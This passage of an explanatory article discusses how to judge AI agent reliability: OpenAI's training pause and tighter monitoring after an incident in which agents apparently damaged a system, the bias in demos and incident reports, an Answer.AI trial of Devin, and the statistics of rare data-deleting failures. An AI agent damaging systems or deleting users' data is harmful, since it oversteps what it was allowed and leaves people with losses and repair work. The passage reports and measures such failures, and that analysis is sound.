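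OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It attributes the pause to "the recent Hugging Face incident". Hugging Face is a company that hosts many of the world's publicly available AI models. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, tried to break into them itself and extended its monitoring. Some other work resumed under tighter controls, while some remained on hold.

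OpenAI has an interest in presenting its response favourably, but it had little reason to invent a security failure or an expensive pause. The incident also shows that counts of agents' running time don't distinguish hours spent damaging a system from hours spent fixing bugs, or subtract the hours that staff then spend on repairs.

### Why demonstrations and incidents don't give a failure rate

Demonstrations and incident reports don't show how often agents fail, because neither includes the total number of attempts. People choose which demonstrations to publish, and incident reports describe attempts that went badly enough to attract attention.

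A company can produce an honest video of a success even if its agent usually fails. If an agent completes a task 20% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten recordings is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%.

Incidents mislead in the opposite direction, because popular products have more of them. An agent that destroys data once in 100,000 sessions would do so about ten times a day at a million sessions a day. A product that is 100 times as dangerous but has only 100 sessions a day would do so about once every ten days, so the safer product would attract far more bad publicity.

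A product trial is better evidence because the testers can report every attempt. In January 2025, three researchers at the AI company Answer.AI described a month of using Devin, a $500-a-month autonomous agent from the start-up Cognition. Devin failed at 14 of the 20 tasks they gave it, succeeded at three and produced inconclusive results on the other three. It did well at copying data from Notion into Google Sheets, but spent more than a day trying to deploy several applications in a way that the hosting service didn't support. The researchers could not predict which tasks Devin would complete, even when they resembled tasks it had already completed.

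Three successes in 20 tasks is a rate of 15%. If the tasks had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 36%. But three people at one company chose the tasks based on what they wanted to try, so the rate could be quite different elsewhere. The test also covered a product that predates Claude Code, and is now useful mainly as a record of how far early autonomous agents fell short of their marketing.

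Measuring how often rare disasters happen takes much larger trials. If *n* independent sessions pass without a disaster, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a disaster in any one session is about 3/*n*. To show that an agent deletes important data in fewer than one session in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 sessions without a deletion. A developer who ran five sessions every day would need more than 16 years to run that many, and the vendor would have replaced the agent long before then. Vendors have enough sessions to estimate such a rate, but they would also have to find the deletions that users never reported.
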